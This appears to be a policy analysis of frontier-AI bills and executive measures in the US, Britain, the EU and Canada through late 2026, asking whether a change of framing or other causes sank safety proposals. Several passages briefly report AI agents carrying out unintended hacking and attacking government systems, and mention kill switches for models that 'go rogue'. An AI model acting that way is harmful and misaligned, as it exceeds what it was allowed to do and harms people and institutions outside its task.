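SAFE AI is the only one of the three current bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and the only one that would have the government do the testing itself. Evaluators would examine a model before a company used it internally and before release, which addresses the gap that the summer's incidents exposed. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. To enforce a limit on inputs, it would need to know how much computation a company was using, the sort of information Biden's reporting rule would have collected.

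SAFE AI's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028.

The July FRONTIER Act called for public transparency reports and incident reports, much as Illinois does. Lieu and Moran's bill would also require incident reports, and would make companies preserve forensic records so that investigators can learn from failures, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The bill's main provision would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that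 he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is more modest. It would have CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

Other proposals are less settled:

- A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, Stan wrote, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. A bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, probably the same one, was still a long way from a deal in October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.
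- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published six principles to guide both legislation and executive action. Unlike the bills above, her plan, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), treats catastrophic risks together with "other AI harms".
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence altogether.
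- Anthropic circulated a draft of its own, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it weaker than FRONTIER, and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

Compulsory testing would not by itself give the testers much power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint under which developers must submit every frontier model to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore end up approving models by default.

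### Would MONITOR formalise current practice?

Hashim and his colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The administration's published policy contradicts this. Section 3(c) disclaims any authority for licensing or preclearance, the August framework is voluntary, and the accord added no requirements. At the signing ceremony, Vice President Vance praised working with companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

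The claim better fits what the administration did in June, when Commerce demanded a licence for Anthropic's model. But that was one decision about one company, not a licensing system. MONITOR would require every developer of an advanced model to get approval, and developers would know this in advance. The bill would turn an exceptional use of export law into a general rule, against the administration's stated policy. The no-licensing clause would not prevent this, since Congress can create a licence regardless of an executive order.

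CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

### Biden's order beside the measures of 2026

The next table compares EO 14110 with the federal measures in place by early December 2026, excluding bills that have not passed.

| Subject | EO 14110 (2023) | Federal measures of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of training runs | Compulsory reports on plans | None | Not returned |
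| Large computing clusters | Compulsory reports on location and power | None | Not returned |
| Which models count | More than 10²⁶ operations | Cyber ability on a classified NSA benchmark | Better aimed, but secret and limited to cyber |
| Access to the model | Not required; US AISI tested by agreement | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to partners | Returned, with more senior sponsors |
| Test results | Companies had to report red-team results | Outside auditors, under a voluntary accord | Weaker in law, but more independent |
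| Loss of human control | One of three named threats | Unintended hacking, in the accord only | Partly returned |
| Stopping a release | No such power | No general power; an export licence for one developer | Goes further, case by case |
| Discrimination, workers and privacy | Covered | Not covered | Not returned |

Voluntary testing was never stranded, because CAISI carried on with it throughout 2025. In 2026 it gained sponsors with more influence than CAISI, a small office inside NIST. They included the Treasury, the NSA and eventually the director of national intelligence. Compulsory reporting has found sponsors in Congress, so it is no longer stranded if the new incident and transparency reports count as the same proposal. The register of computing clusters still has no obvious sponsor.

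### What reopened the window

Trump signed EO 14409 in June, before the Hugging Face incident and before anyone outside OpenAI seems to have known about the German website, so those incidents cannot explain the order. Mythos can explain it, but that was a demonstration of what a model could do rather than an accident. In Kingdon's terms, the problem became harder to ignore while the president and the proposal stayed much the same.

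Security framing cannot have been enough by itself either. The White House had described frontier models as a national security risk in July 2025, but no framework for early access followed for almost a year. In May 2026, Trump backed away from the draft as a brake on the industry, even though most of it dealt with cybersecurity. The framing did shape the result. With the NSA and the Treasury in charge, officials wrote a cyber benchmark and left biological weapons and loss of control for later.

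The incidents are a more plausible cause of the autumn's measures. The accord's language on unintended hacking matches what the companies had been disclosing, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate put the summer's events at the top of its letter. But the incidents led only to promises and drafts, not to any law.

Public opinion probably mattered most to the strength of the bills. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections of November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres mattered a great deal to them. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity costs. Still, Trahan dropped the override of state laws only after the election, and neither SAFE AI nor MONITOR contains one.

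The new Democratic majority will not be enough to pass pre-release review bills. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House, where overriding a veto takes about 290 votes. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

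## Was it the change of framing, or would the proposals have failed anyway?

The simplest account of 2025 is that governments stopped talking about safety and so the safety proposals died. For that to be true of any one proposal, four things have to hold:

1. In late 2024 it had a sponsor with the power and the will to carry it through.
2. The events of 2025 removed that sponsor.
3. The change of framing, from safety to innovation, did this, and not something else that happened at the same time.
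4. The proposal would otherwise have had a good chance.

Few of the proposals pass all four tests. Some were in trouble well before January 2025, and the American election alone could explain the loss of others. The most useful cases for checking whether the change of framing mattered are proposals that failed before Trump took office and those in places where the same people stayed in charge.

### California's veto

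SB 1047 went much further than Biden's order. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch the models off. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

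Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, five weeks before the presidential election. He made two main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The first was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The second was that the bill ignored how people use a model, so it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

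He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He also pointed to US AISI, which he said was preparing guidance against "demonstrable risks to public safety". Eight months later Lutnick said the renamed institute should work on "demonstrable risks", so that phrase, at least, predates the new administration.

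Newsom's stated reasons do not fully explain the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which, like the vetoed bill, starts at 10²⁶ operations and applies regardless of where a model is used. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the attorney general's power to hold developers liable for harm. Both were heavy burdens on companies, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) describes "fierce industry opposition" to the earlier bill. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". The evidence for lobbying is circumstantial, since Newsom never cited the opposition as a reason, but lobbying fits the changes between the two bills better than his explanation does.

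The order of events in California counts against blaming the change of framing. Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, while Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and signed the weaker SB 53 eight months after Trump revoked the order. If anything, the federal retreat helped SB 53.

### The institute's bill in Congress

The Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, would have given US AISI the statutory basis it lacked. Its sponsors were the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. The Senate Commerce Committee pulled the bill from a meeting in May 2024, as DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) recounts, and approved it on July 31. The committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records a voice vote, which is not counted. No opponent insisted on a count, but the vote doesn't show how many members were enthusiastic about the bill.

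The bill then ran out of time. In August, Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called passage "unlikely this Congress" because the August recess and the election left so few working days. Both law firms thought some of the committee's AI provisions might become law as part of a larger must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill. Congress did include some AI programmes in the defence bill for 2025, but it had not passed a statute for the institute when the session ended in January.

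The bill from Senators Blackburn, Cantwell and Young is a better test of framing than the veto, because its sponsors had already made the switch that others made in 2025 and put "innovation" in its title. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024) presented it as a way to "maintain America's leadership in the global race" to develop AI, and only then mentioned that it authorised a safety institute. The bill failed even with this framing, sponsors in both parties, and the backing of Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and dozens of other organisations.

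The election might have ended the bill's last chance to pass in November and December, when Republicans had an obvious reason to wait for their own president. But the lawyers had concluded three months earlier that the bill would fail.

Most AI bills in Congress fail, so one bill's failure hardly needs a special explanation. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed eight bipartisan bills that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had endorsed and Congress had not passed. One of them, which its sponsors had named the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have set up federal oversight of frontier models to reduce the risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

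### Britain's missing bill

Labour has governed Britain since July 2024, although Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, ministers promised "appropriate" legislation on the most powerful AI models but did not announce a bill. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, written as Starmer took office, already said that regulation "seems to have been pushed off".

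The original plan was a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit large language models for safety checks. Ministers delayed it twice. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*, a brief secondary account, attributes the first delay partly to a wish to align with Trump and partly to fear of deterring investment. Ministers then decided to wait for a wider bill that would also cover copyright.

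Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, also warned that the delay might reflect an effort to move closer to Washington, according to Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025). Lord Holmes, a peer with an AI bill of his own, said the government was "siding instead with the US and Big Tech", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). Both were inferring a motive from outside government, though Onwurah belonged to the governing party and had little to gain by embarrassing it.

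The argument for a law grew much stronger in 2026, after AI agents from American companies attacked government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. Ministers have sent mixed signals since.

- **Late September.** Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training.
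- **October 12.** In a speech, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that the government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported.
- **Mid-October.** The government proposed a new clause for that bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.
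- **November 18.** A committee of MPs published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed ten gaps, among them the lack of any statutory power to get access to a model or to halt its deployment.
- **December 6.** The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

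Reynolds's objection to compulsory testing was about access to AI models, not the merits of testing. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, quotes him as worrying that Britain might pass a law and then lose "access to the frontier models". Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead UK AISI to lose its early access to American systems. That same week, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal practice, so Reynolds refused compulsory testing despite a strong security rationale for it.

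Britain's dependence on American companies explains this better than framing does. Those companies could keep a model out of Britain whoever was president, though a president who dislikes foreign regulation makes a threat to do so more believable. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience supports his view, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed its code. But the EU is a far larger market, so a company would give up much less by staying out of Britain.

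### The EU's liability directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm.

EU legislators never agreed on the AI Liability Directive. While they argued, as Pinsent Masons noted, a revised product liability law that covers AI software came into force, and this removed part of the reason for a second law. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, saying it foresaw no agreement. It withdrew the proposal later that year.

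The work programme came out on February 11, 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, too soon for officials to have written a year's programme in response to his speech. Europe's turn to competitiveness had also begun earlier. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, criticised the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models in a report on the EU economy, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised to act on it.

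Outside the United States, this case best supports the framing explanation. The Commission kept the same president, but the official language moved towards competitiveness and the Commission dropped a proposal about harm. But the directive had already been stuck for more than two years, so the new language may only have made it easier to give up.

### Canada's AI and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The bill was still in committee when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on January 6, 2025, and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, and C-27 lapsed along with other unfinished government bills.

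Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed two weeks before Trump's inauguration, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Trudeau's party, which had sponsored the act, won the April election under Mark Carney and could have brought it back, but did not do so that spring. In June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less weight on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. The change of framing may therefore help explain why the government did not quickly revive the act, but it cannot explain why the act lapsed.

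The five cases compare as follows.

| Proposal | First clear sign of trouble | Reason given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Veto, September 2024 | Singled out large models and ignored their use | Defeated; the narrower SB 53 is in force |
| S. 4178, on US AISI | Pulled from a committee meeting, May 2024 | None official; observers blamed lack of time | Lapsed; a House committee approved a successor in June 2026 |
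| UK frontier AI bill | No bill in the King's Speech, July 2024 | At first a wider bill; now the risk of losing access to models | No bill; a clause in the cyber bill would cover some of it |
| EU liability directive | Stalled after 2022 | No agreement in sight | Withdrawn |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Prorogation, January 6, 2025 | None concerning AI | Lapsed; it would need a new bill |

All five proposals were already in trouble before January 20, 2025. Most were bills, which move slowly and often fail, so they are not a random sample. The federal measures that had an active sponsor in late 2024 mostly came from the executive branch.

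### What the election explains

The election is the simplest explanation for the failure of those executive measures. The Republicans had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, they won, and Trump repealed it on his first day. If Kamala Harris had won, the Commerce Department would probably have finished its reporting rule in 2025, about when the first training runs passed the threshold.

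Nobody can fully separate the effect of the change in framing from that of the Republican promise in Washington, because the promise was itself a framing, with the party attacking the order as a brake on innovation. It helps to compare measures that faced the same officials but had different rationales. The reporting rule had a defence rationale and the AI Diffusion Rule was a national security measure, yet both fell, while DNA screening came back stronger. If the rationale had decided the matter, the first two should have done better.

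People who knew the programme well expected factors other than the change of framing to matter. In January 2025 ARI correctly predicted that US AISI would survive in some form with "at the very least, a new name", and that the reporting rule was "unlikely to survive in its current form" because Republicans objected to using the Defense Production Act as its legal basis.

Timing is a poor guide to the cause because other events happened in the same month. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) notes that China announced an AI investment fund on January 19, a day before the revocation. DeepSeek's R1 model and Stargate, a $500 billion American data centre project, followed within days. Republicans had promised the revocation six months earlier, so none of these events can have caused it. But they may well have hardened attitudes by the Paris summit, and so might have pushed governments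 towards talk of competition whoever had won the election.

### Executive action, lobbying and lost advocates

Biden's reliance on executive action explains how fast his measures fell, but not why anyone wanted them gone. He also had less choice than it might seem, because Congress was not passing AI bills of any kind. The EU put its duties for general-purpose models into a statute, and their dates did not change even while the Commission was cutting back other digital rules. A measure without a statute is vulnerable to its own side as well as to the opposition. In Britain, Peter Kyle dropped bias from UK AISI's work in 2025 without a change of government.

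Lobbying had more influence on what the proposals contained than on whether they survived. It is probably why California did not get the liability and shutdown provisions of SB 1047. But the largest companies also wanted a statute for the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress did not pass one.

The loss of advocates came too late to matter much. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 after two years, citing "a lack of funding" in its farewell newsletter. The newsletter mentions the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May, so the group kept working for months after Trump revoked the order. Its director, Green-Lowe, had appealed to the public for money after traditional donors turned the group down, with a 30-day deadline. A post-mortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, admits to hiring mistakes but also blames funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy and preferring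 to pay for research.

Those are insiders' accounts, and people who have just lost their funding are likely to fault the funders, but neither account gives the change of government as the reason for closing. Other groups continued, with ARI lobbying Congress and three advocacy groups backing SB 53. A better-funded movement might have got S. 4178 onto the Senate floor in 2024, but it is not obvious that the bill stalled for lack of money.

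The strongest case for the change of framing as the cause is UK AISI's work on bias. The governing party did not change in 2025, the institute kept its money and staff, and Kyle dropped the subject in the same announcement that replaced "safety" with "security". But the work may not have had a sponsor to lose, since the tests the institute described in 2024 did not cover bias.

### Records that would separate the causes

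Some of the evidence that could settle these questions already exists, and some of it may never become public.

- **Dated drafts.** If the British government wrote a draft of its narrow bill before November 2024 and shelved it afterwards, that would point to the American election. If there was never a draft, the promise was weak from the start. No draft has been published. Drafts settled a similar dispute over EO 14409.
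- **Votes.** A recorded vote on S. 4178 would have shown whether Republicans supported the institute before their party won. The voice vote leaves no such record, and the full Senate never voted on the bill.
- **Comments.** The Commerce Department took public comments on the reporting rule until October 2024, and the new administration asked for views on its action plan early in 2025. A company that accepted the rule in the first set and attacked it in the second would have been following the politics. One that objected both times would have had a real complaint about cost or secrecy. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.
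- **Officials' accounts.** Newsom and Reynolds gave their reasons in public, which is why their decisions are easier to judge than most. Any notes from the unpublished review under EO 14179 would be the most valuable record of all, because they could show whether the reviewers objected to a measure's purpose, its cost or its legal basis, or only to the president who had ordered it.
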